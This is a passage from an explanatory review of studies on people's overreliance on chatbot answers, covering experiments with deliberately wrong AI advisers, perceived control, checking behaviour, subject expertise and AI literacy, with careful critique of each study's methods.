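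Both groups' scores may have changed for reasons other than experience. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the second time, because chance helped to make their first scores extreme. The employees also had training during the pilot, and there was no group without Copilot to compare them with.

### An assistant that is always wrong

These panel studies followed people's opinions of AI without recording how often the AI was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, controlled the AI's accuracy in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again.

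The adviser, usually a language model, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants got feedback, which meant seeing the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

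| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (386 adults) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
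| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 61% of students adopted the answer of an adviser they had just seen get four out of four questions wrong. The adviser was right in the fifth conversation for about half of the students, so this figure isn't a rate of overreliance. The researchers had also picked questions that the students were unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

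In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference at all.

The third experiment comes closest to measuring overreliance. The last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students got feedback. Among those who didn't, 48% gave up their correct answer after talking to an assistant that had been wrong every time. The rate was 38% for an assistant that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among students who got feedback, only 21% gave up their correct answer after talking to the assistant that had always been wrong.

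However, feedback also made students more likely to follow the assistant when it was wrong. Of those who had seen the helpful assistant proved right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer when it argued for a wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had received equally good advice without confirmation. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, the students who switched after feedback may have been reasonable, since the assistant had a perfect record. But such feedback teaches people how much to trust an adviser in general, and doesn't help them recognise when it is wrong. People who use a chatbot that is nearly always right will get plenty of this confirmation.

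### What participants learned from errors

Trust in the assistants mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the mixed assistant adopted its answer 77% of the time in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful assistant and rose from 80% to 95% for the helpful one. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, there was no systematic change.

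Students without feedback resisted some of the false answers. When an assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 53% of the time if it was the unhelpful assistant and 83% of the time if it was the helpful one. But rejecting individual answers didn't make them warier of the assistant, and by the fifth conversation they followed both assistants equally often. Unlike the user in the worked example, who adds up the errors she notices, these students either didn't keep a tally or didn't act on it.

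Afterwards, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). With feedback, the averages were 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so students couldn't tell an assistant that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time.

An accurate opinion of the assistant didn't always protect students from its bad advice. Those who had feedback rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although most had just followed it. They also thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

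### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone seeking advice got feedback, and across all five conversations they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive in the last conversation than a mixed record did, but it made no significant difference for human advisers.

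Participants noticed that helpful AI and human advisers were seldom wrong (2.4 and 2.8, respectively, on the error scale). Yet they were more inclined to follow the helpful AI in real life (5.4 out of 7) than the helpful humans (4.3).

The human advisers' arguments may explain this. They had to defend an assigned answer on a subject they often knew little about, and even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 was more convincing than random strangers, but it doesn't show that people prefer AI to a pharmacist. Of the participants who had a human adviser, 53% thought they had been talking to an AI.

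In the last conversation, participants adopted 78% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The gap between right and wrong answers was wider for human advisers, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Several features of the experiments probably made people easier to mislead than they are at home. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and weren't allowed to look anything up. The advisers also argued for false answers on purpose, whereas a chatbot that errs by accident may correct itself when the user questions it. Participants had only five short conversations, which gave them much less experience than a year of use would. But longer use would help only if it brought more feedback, and a user who couldn't see the right answers would spend the year in the same position as the students in the second experiment.

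### Have frequent users found the right tasks?

Frequent users may have a good reason to trust chatbots more, perhaps because they have learned what chatbots do well and stopped using them for the rest. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of letters and 18% of charts wrong. A newcomer who asks for equal numbers of each will get errors in 10% of them, while an experienced user who asks for nine letters for every chart will get errors in only 3.6%. The experienced user is right to have more trust in the output she gets, even if she is no better at spotting mistakes.

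There is some evidence that people use chatbots for the tasks that suit them. After eight weeks with Copilot, employees in a study by Shoghli and colleagues still used it for communication and summaries, but used it less for data, charts and presentations. The Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and had little trust in its citations. If frequent users generally choose tasks this well, the correlation between use and trust is no cause for concern.

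But people can only give up using a chatbot for a task if they see it fail. Wrong labels on a chart are easy to see, while users can't tell that a summary leaves out the most important paragraph unless they read the original, which they wanted to avoid. So the fact that employees still ask for summaries is only weak evidence that the summaries are good.

The Edinburgh survey also has a result that doesn't fit this explanation well. Of all the tasks, trust in ChatGPT's references was the strongest predictor of overall trust in ChatGPT, although inventing references is one of its best-known faults. If the students trusted ChatGPT overall because they stuck to tasks it does well, their trust shouldn't depend so heavily on a task it does badly. A general good impression that influences every rating would explain the result better.

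A user who chooses suitable tasks for a chatbot may come to trust it with good reason, but that trust can cause problems when the task changes. The man with the bad back may have excellent grounds for trusting his chatbot with recipes and letters but none for trusting it about warfarin.

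## Perceived control and the choice to check

The man with the bad back knows he doesn't have to accept the chatbot's answer about warfarin. He can ask again, search the web or phone an out-of-hours pharmacist. This freedom could protect him from a false answer, but it could also make him feel safe enough not to check.

*Perceived control* is a user's belief that they can steer the chatbot, catch its errors and limit the harm. *Actual control* is how far they can really do so. Suppose a user believes she can spot 8 out of 10 wrong answers by reading carefully, but can really spot only 2. She will miss 8 errors in 10 while expecting to miss 2. Actual control also helps people only when they use it, and they can lose some of it once they act on an answer. For example, a user can close the chat at any time, but that won't undo the effects of a pill he has already taken on the chatbot's advice.

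Chatbot users choose what to ask and can look elsewhere for an answer, so the risk of a wrong answer feels voluntary. According to risk research, this should make the risk seem smaller, which would make checking the answer seem less worth the effort.

### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the *illusion of control* in 1975 and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant" (quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, 2024). She found that people become overconfident when a situation involves competition, choice, familiarity and involvement, which are typical of skilled activities. For example, someone who picks her own lottery numbers may feel more likely to win than someone who gets a random ticket.

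Using a chatbot involves at least three of these features. Users choose what to ask, many of them do it every day, and some put a lot of work into rewording their questions. But users have some real control over a chatbot's answers, unlike the outcome of a lottery, because a clearer question often gets a better answer. The man will probably get better advice if he mentions the warfarin than if he asks only about back pain. His mistake, if he makes one, would be to overestimate how much control he has. According to *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024), Thompson and colleagues extended Langer's theory to controllable situations in 2007, so the theory can in principle cover this case.

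Asking the chatbot the same question again could easily produce an illusion of this kind, because a repeated answer feels like a second opinion but does little to check the first. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of yes-or-no drug questions right, always repeats its right answers, and repeats 90% of its wrong ones. If it gives the same answer twice, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 10% to about 9%. If an independent source that is also right 90% of the time gives the same answer instead, the chance falls to about 1%.

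### An algorithm that people can adjust

Some of the best evidence that people value control over a machine comes from research on forecasting. People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the causes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust it. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them about a statistical model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and gave different groups different amounts of control over it:

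- one group had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or their own;
- one could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles;
- one could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students;
- one saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were much more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. How much they could modify them made surprisingly little difference. They seem to have wanted *some* control rather than a lot, since a change of 10 percentiles can't fully correct an error of 17.5 even if the forecaster knows the right answer. In the third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes similar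 work by Penton and colleagues, in which people preferred actions that gave them control to actions that led to the best outcome.

So a little control can increase reliance. This helped in these experiments because people were relying too little on a model that forecast better than people do. The desire for control could just as easily draw people towards a bad model, but the experiments didn't test this. Participants also couldn't look up a student's real score, so adjusting a forecast meant mixing in their own opinion, whereas a chatbot user who checks an answer can find new evidence.

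### A chatbot with a search button

*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which people could find such evidence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong by design. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

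People still accepted many wrong answers. Based on the paper's fitted models, a typical participant using the plainer of two chatbot versions accepted 70–75% of its right answers and 35–45% of its wrong ones, so participants could tell the two apart to some extent. But those who rejected a wrong answer often chose another wrong one, and when the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant chose the correct option only about 15–25% of the time.

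The number of ordinary websites that people visited had no clear relationship with their accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, a participant who searched for the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right could easily find pages that supported the chatbot's answer, 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a right. The search button therefore gave people less control than it seemed to. Most facts are easier to look up, including the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, so the experiment probably underestimates how much checking would help the man.

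Everyone in the experiment could use a search engine, so the results can't show whether having access to one reduces overreliance. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which searching the web reduced blind agreement with an AI's medical answers, although people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

The participants may also have been unusually careful. Most people dropped out when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them. The researchers then excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but a very overreliant person would behave the same way.

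### Who resisted the wrong answers

The table shows odds ratios calculated from the coefficients in *The Decision to Verify*. Each ratio compares the odds of answering correctly for two participants who are one standard deviation apart on one characteristic but otherwise alike. A ratio above 1 means the participant who scored higher on that characteristic had better odds.

| One standard deviation higher on | When the chatbot was wrong | When the chatbot was right |
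|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| Familiarity with the question's topic | 0.64 | 1.42 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 2.48 | 0.21 |
| Confidence in one's own answer | 1.46 | 1.06 (not significant) |
| Chatbot literacy | 1.51 | 0.86 (not significant) |

Trust and familiarity made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers in general, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Doubting the chatbot's ability had the opposite effect. Confidence and chatbot literacy were associated with better answers when the chatbot was wrong and made no clear difference when it was right. This is what we would expect if they reflect better judgment and not just more or less suspicion.

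Some of these labels are broader than what the questions measured. "Familiarity" refers to the topic of the question, not to chatbots, and average ratings for the six questions ranged from only 1.7 to 2.3 out of 7. So most of the "more familiar" participants knew a little about the topic instead of nothing, which may have been just enough to make a wrong answer sound right. "Chatbot literacy" is participants' own rating of how well they know seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination".

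The timing of the ratings also matters. Participants rated their confidence and the chatbot's difficulty after each question, but rated their trust in chatbots only after answering all six. Catching the chatbot in an error may therefore have lowered a participant's trust in chatbots. The researchers treat trust as something participants had before the study, which may be largely true, but the data can't establish it.

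### What drove the decision to check

Most participants either always checked or never checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 visited none. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation in website visits that the model did not explain, and differences between questions accounted for almost none.

In the experiment, people were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This seriously weakens the idea that users can protect themselves from errors by checking whatever seems suspicious. The wrong answers had the same form as the right ones, including working links, so participants had little reason to suspect them unless they already knew the subject.

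Trust was the strongest predictor of checking among the characteristics the researchers measured. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to open a website or consult another AI, but more likely to message the experiment's chatbot. Some of those messages were probably attempts to check, and if so, the most trusting people were checking the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. Participants were also more likely to visit ordinary websites if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Chatbot literacy made no clear difference to whether people checked, so any benefit it had must have come from how they judged what they read.

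Some participants described themselves as more selective than their website visits suggest. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 gave replies that the researchers classed as checking only under certain conditions. Yet only 54 people visited websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 must have visited them every time or never. These participants may have varied their checking in other ways, such as by asking another chatbot, or found that all six questions met their conditions. But some may have sincerely believed they were deciding case by case when they were following a habit. Another participant acknowledged trusting the chatbot out of habit: "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

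People who usually consulted more AI sources were more accurate, and the researchers suggest checking one AI's answer with another. Their own analysis gives reason to doubt that this improves accuracy, because participants did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who consult several AIs may instead be more careful or more skilled at finding things out.

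### Asking for advice and being given it

People also exercise control by deciding whether to consult an AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, ran two experiments in which Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In one, 200 people could request advice that the researchers had generated with GPT-4. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people either to receive this advice for two events or to plan all four alone.

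Among people who requested the advice, 53% of plans were very similar to it (a similarity score above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 25% among people who received it by random assignment. Colombatto and colleagues describe these plans as copied verbatim and conclude that people who seek advice are more likely to hand over the whole task. "Verbatim" slightly overstates the similarity, since 5% of plans by people who declined the advice also scored above 0.80.

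Self-selection could produce such a difference even if asking for advice changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose 25 people in 100 would copy any advice they saw. If all 100 receive it, 25% copy. If only 50 ask for it, including all 25 copiers, 50% of those who ask will copy. People in the experiment were more likely to request advice if they had little confidence in their own planning and a lot in the AI's, which is evidence of this kind of selection.

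Self-selection can't easily explain the whole gap, however, because participants requested advice for 81% of the events. Even if they had also been shown advice for the other 19% and nobody had copied it, the rate for all events would have been about 43% (0.81 × 53%), well above 25%. Unless the two samples were very different, something else must have contributed. The experiments took place months apart. Half of the people who could request advice were assigned prose and the rest bullet points, whereas everyone who received advice in the later experiment got bullet points. People in the later experiment also had to plan an event alone before seeing any advice, which may have got them used to doing their own work.

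Choosing to ask may also have made people more attached to the advice, which would be consistent with Langer's work on choice. To test this properly, researchers could let everyone ask for advice, randomly decide who gets it, and compare those people with others who receive it without asking.

The random assignment does provide good evidence about errors of omission. The researchers had deleted some important steps from the advice, such as reserving a campsite. People who received the advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their plans, while people who planned alone included 25%. Seeing a polished but incomplete list apparently made people less likely to think of what was missing, despite a notice that AI systems can make mistakes and a $10 prize for the most complete plan. Overall, though, plans written with the advice contained 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44%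 for plans written without it. Relying on the advice was therefore a good strategy on average, and most of the people who received it would have written worse plans without it.

### Checking in everyday conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines everyday chatbot use, where nobody plants errors or pays people to answer questions. It analyses 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. People had shared the conversations in one collection publicly and had agreed to let researchers record those in the other. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

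The researchers had a language model sort these responses into three types. A user *checks* by asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), *challenges* by disputing the answer or correcting it, and *accepts* by carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's check and challenge labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

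Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. This group included 14% of conversations about technical problems, the highest share for any topic, and 5% of those about writing. Users were also far more likely to check or challenge if they had just done so, mostly because some conversations contained more checking and challenging throughout.

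This looks like the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers in *The Decision to Verify*, but a single conversation may not reflect a user's habits. A user who repeatedly challenges the chatbot may be sceptical, or may be normally trusting but have code that keeps crashing.

The 71% of responses that count as accepting don't measure overreliance, because the logs don't record whether the answers were right or whether the user clicked a source, opened another tab or called a pharmacist. Someone who confirms an answer elsewhere and then asks the next question will appear to have accepted it unchecked. Users may also have searched before the chat. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults in which about a third had used language models for health questions, and 62% of those said they still usually turned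 to a search engine first.

The logs can also make people look more careful than they are. Biswas and Lin had to leave out replies that the user never answered, so the data miss someone who reads that ibuprofen is safe, closes the chat and takes the pill. Many of the recorded checks consisted only of asking the chatbot about its own answer. Users who wanted to follow a source often had no link to click, because 31.9% of the chatbots' replies referred to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Some sources may have been lost when the conversations were exported.

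### Following health advice

Surveys can cover the checks people make outside the chat. For *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Of these, 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. About a fifth of the 63 said they had cross-checked the information, and about half said they had followed the advice.

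| Source of health information | Users | Cross-checked | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

With so few chatbot users, the true rates for similar people could plausibly range from 11% to 31% for cross-checking and from 36% to 61% for following the advice. The percentages are also shares of people, rather than of answers. Someone who searches for health information every week has many more chances to cross-check something than someone who asked a chatbot once, so the gap between search engines and chatbots may partly reflect how often people used each.

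Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious because fewer of them followed the advice. But 30 people followed the advice and only 12 reported cross-checking, so at least 18 followed it without reporting a cross-check. Some of them had little reason to check. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness, where a bad answer often does little harm. Only 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. The survey didn't cover whether the advice was right, so the number who overrelied is unknown.

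People who described how they cross-checked a chatbot mentioned web searches, medical websites, publications and a podcast, but no doctor or pharmacist. Among people who cross-checked information from search engines, consulting a health professional was the most common method. The chatbot results come from only 16 mentions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Across all the sources they used, people with a better opinion of AI cross-checked slightly less (ρ = −0.13) and followed advice slightly more (ρ = 0.13). The paper's discussion section misstates the first result as more cross-checking. Familiarity with ChatGPT was almost unrelated to cross-checking (ρ = 0.01).

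### Does feeling in control cause overreliance?

Only one of these studies included a direct question about how much control people felt. In the experiment where people could request advice, participants planned their events and then rated how far they felt "in control" when using AI for such decisions. Their ratings didn't clearly predict how often they had requested advice (p = 0.175) or how closely they had followed it. This is weak evidence against the claim, because participants gave the rating at the end and the researchers analysed it together with other attitudes that probably overlap with it, such as comfort in relying on AI. The researchers also measured reliance on mostly sound advice, not acceptance of false statements.

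The closest thing to support is a small study of people who helped build their own AI. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, interviewed 12 people in Britain while each shaped an AI agent to represent their views on household energy. They corrected the agent's description of them, tested the agent and refined it, and most came to feel it represented them well. Fell then asked each person and their agent the same questions separately, and their answers only partly matched. The agents' answers were more decisive than the people's and more similar to one another.

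Fell argues that helping to build an agent can work as an "overtrust engine". That fits Langer's finding about involvement, but Fell's study had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help, and such people might have trusted their agents just as much. Judging whether an agent represents someone's energy preferences also differs from judging a fact about drugs, especially since people may not have settled preferences for the agent to match.

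None of these studies randomly varied how much control people had over a chatbot and then counted the wrong answers they accepted, and such experiments are hard to find. The claim that feeling in control causes overreliance is therefore plausible but almost untested. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that giving people the means to check doesn't ensure that they check the answers that are wrong.

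A sense of control could instead encourage checking. People who believe they can understand a drug leaflet are more likely to read it than people who expect to be baffled. The effect probably depends on what people feel they can control. Someone who thinks he can recognize a bad answer by reading it has a reason not to check, but someone who thinks a phone call would settle the matter has a reason to make one.

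An experiment could separate these beliefs by adding a "double-check" button to a chatbot. For some users the button would consult an independent source, for others it would only make the chatbot restate its answer, and a third group would have no button. If people with the useless button accepted more wrong answers than people with none, the feeling of control would be the cause, because both groups would have the same actual control. The researchers would also need to record who pressed the button, to distinguish people who accepted an error because the restated answer reassured them from people who never pressed the button because having it made them feel safe.

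## Personal expertise, AI literacy and self-confidence

People who think they can recognise a bad answer may be right. If a chatbot gave a false answer about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a nurse who looks after patients on warfarin could see the error at once. A software engineer who has never heard of warfarin probably couldn't, despite knowing far more about how chatbots work. A man asking about ibuprofen for his bad back may know little about medicine or chatbots but feel just as sure of his judgment.

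A study of "expertise" could be measuring *subject expertise*, which is knowledge of the question's topic; *AI literacy*, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail; or *self-confidence*, which is a person's belief in their own competence, justified or not.

Subject expertise should reduce overreliance, though a little knowledge may increase it, as it seemed to in *The Decision to Verify*. AI-literate people know that a fluent answer can be false, but not necessarily which answers are. They might check more, or they might use chatbots for more things and overrate their ability to spot errors. The effect of self-confidence depends on what people are confident about. People who are sure of their own answer will tend to reject a chatbot that contradicts them, even when it is right, while people who are sure they can spot a chatbot's mistakes will tend to accept whatever looks fine.

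Studies can seem to disagree when they mix up different kinds of expertise. Suppose nurses accept 20% of a chatbot's wrong answers about drugs, engineers accept 60%, and everyone else accepts 50%. Expertise will appear to reduce overreliance in a study whose experts are mostly nurses, and to increase it in one whose experts are mostly engineers.

The way studies measure expertise also makes their findings harder to interpret. People who rate their own knowledge of AI are partly reporting their self-confidence. Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and other subjects, which measures their training and only indirectly their knowledge. A quiz is better if it covers knowledge that would help someone judge a chatbot's answers.

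### Experts and laypeople with the same wrong advice

Few experiments show experts and novices the same wrong answers from a language model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came close in *AI Knows Best?*, which asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Everyone first read a short guide explaining that good praise credits effort rather than talent. In one part of the experiment, participants judged 20 examples while seeing GPT-4's unexplained verdict on each. Four of the verdicts were wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong verdict had followed it.

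| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong verdicts | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Gave the same wrong answer without seeing a verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Followed right verdicts | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Gave the same right answer without seeing a verdict | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| Total correct with verdicts | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Total correct without verdicts | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The tutors followed the AI's verdicts less often than laypeople did, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Tutors followed right verdicts 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for laypeople, so they were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. Because most of the advice was good, the tutors' extra caution left them with fewer correct answers. If these follow rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the tutors would do better than the laypeople only when the AI was right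 less than about 57% of the time.

This is a weak test of subject expertise, because the tutors did no better than the laypeople when working alone. They may have had the confidence of experts without knowing more about this task. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The rates at which participants followed wrong verdicts are less alarming than they look, because about half of their answers to those questions would have been wrong anyway.

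Radiologists' experience seems to have helped them more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. Experience made a difference almost entirely when the suggestions were wrong, which is what we would expect if it improves people's judgment and doesn't just make them more suspicious.

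Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers had encouraged them to trust the system by making its first ten suggestions correct. The suggestions were also just categories, without the fluent explanation a chatbot would add. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent answers could plausibly make experts more likely to accept errors, but that this is untested.

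Other studies show that professionals accept wrong answers from language models, but they don't compare professionals with novices. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed 25–31% of a model's wrong diagnoses when it answered in its standard format. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. The answer's format appears to have had a much larger effect than being a tutor had in the experiment on praise.

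Nurses may be more prone to overreliance than the warfarin example suggests. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI, and more on its right advice than its wrong advice. The dermatologists judged images in their own specialty, while the nurses judged short primary care cases. Knowledge of the exact question probably protects people more than a professional title does, so a nurse who rarely sees warfarin might accept the chatbot's answer.

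Experts can also gain less from good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistaken diagnosis after an AI suggested the right one. That system analysed images and was not a chatbot, but the result resembles the tutors' reluctance to follow correct verdicts.

### Three findings about AI literacy

Research on AI literacy seems even more contradictory. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (Na, Liu and Yan, 2026) found the reverse. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were worse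 at judging how well they had done with ChatGPT's help.

| Source | How it measured literacy | Outcome | People with higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Quiz (a national index in one study) | Receptivity to AI | Usually less receptive |
| Na and colleagues | Self-rating | Willingness to use AI | More willing |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Accuracy of people's estimates of their own scores | Less accurate |

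Tully and colleagues ran seven studies. The first compared 27 countries using an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity, and the other six tested people's knowledge of AI. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question quiz and then rated on a five-point scale how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower. In another study, 401 people took a different quiz, and those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

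Careless participants could have produced part of this link, because someone who clicks at random will do badly on a quiz and may also report using tools that few people use. Among the students, 42% failed an attention check, but the result remained significant without them.

Tully and colleagues propose that people who don't understand how AI works are more receptive to it because they find it magical. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy scores felt more awe at AI, which accounted for their greater receptivity. They also feared AI more and thought it less capable. Since their receptivity didn't come from thinking AI gave better answers, it is hard to infer that they would accept more of its mistakes.

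The link also depended on the task. Among 1,006 people in the last study, those who knew less about AI were more receptive to it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour or emotions. For other tasks, people who knew more were more receptive. Looking up a drug interaction seems closer to the second group. If so, the main finding doesn't apply to the man's question, and the software engineer may be more inclined than he is to ask a chatbot.

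Na and colleagues surveyed 441 Chinese consumers, who rated their own AI literacy with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence". People who rated themselves one point higher on the seven-point scale were, on average, half a point more willing to use chat-based AI and about a quarter of a point more willing to use medical AI. The researchers describe literacy as double-edged because people with higher literacy also saw more risk in AI, and those who saw more risk were less willing to use it. But they estimated that this added perception of risk lowered willingness by only 0.03 points for chat-based AI and 0.08 for medical AI.

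For chat-based AI, the belief that AI is good for society accounted for most of the positive link. That belief was closely related to self-rated literacy (r = 0.66), perhaps because people who like AI agree with flattering statements about both AI and themselves. Participants rated their literacy at 5.8 out of 7 on average, so few admitted to knowing little. As in Michel and Siegrist's survey, the order of causes is an assumption. The survey's categories also don't match the man's situation well, because "chat-based AI" meant mainly products for everyday conversation, entertainment and companionship, while "medical AI" included surgical robots.

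The two papers differ in their measures of literacy, the tasks they covered, and where their participants lived, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Giving the same people both a quiz and a self-rating in one survey could show whether measurement explains the disagreement.

### Overestimating a score with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test. In the first study, 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each question. They got 13.0 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. The second study had 452 participants, who could earn extra money by estimating their scores accurately. The 245 who used ChatGPT got 13.3 right on average and estimated 17.1.

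Using ChatGPT may not have caused the overestimation. In the second study, the 207 people who worked without it got 9.7 questions right on average and estimated 13.6, so they overestimated by about as much as the ChatGPT users did. ChatGPT users scored almost four questions higher, and their estimates were higher by a similar amount. The ChatGPT users in the first study seemed more overconfident than a much larger group from earlier research, but the two groups came from separate projects.

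Participants who used ChatGPT also rated their AI literacy on 31 items after the test. In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21 and 0.20), though this accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the scale, critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of those four correlations was statistically significant. People with higher technical ratings didn't do significantly worse on the questions, but they gave higher estimates of their own scores.

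In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't establish this. People who think highly of themselves may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the literacy self-ratings. A quiz would have measured participants' actual knowledge of AI.

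### Why keenness, calibration and overreliance can differ

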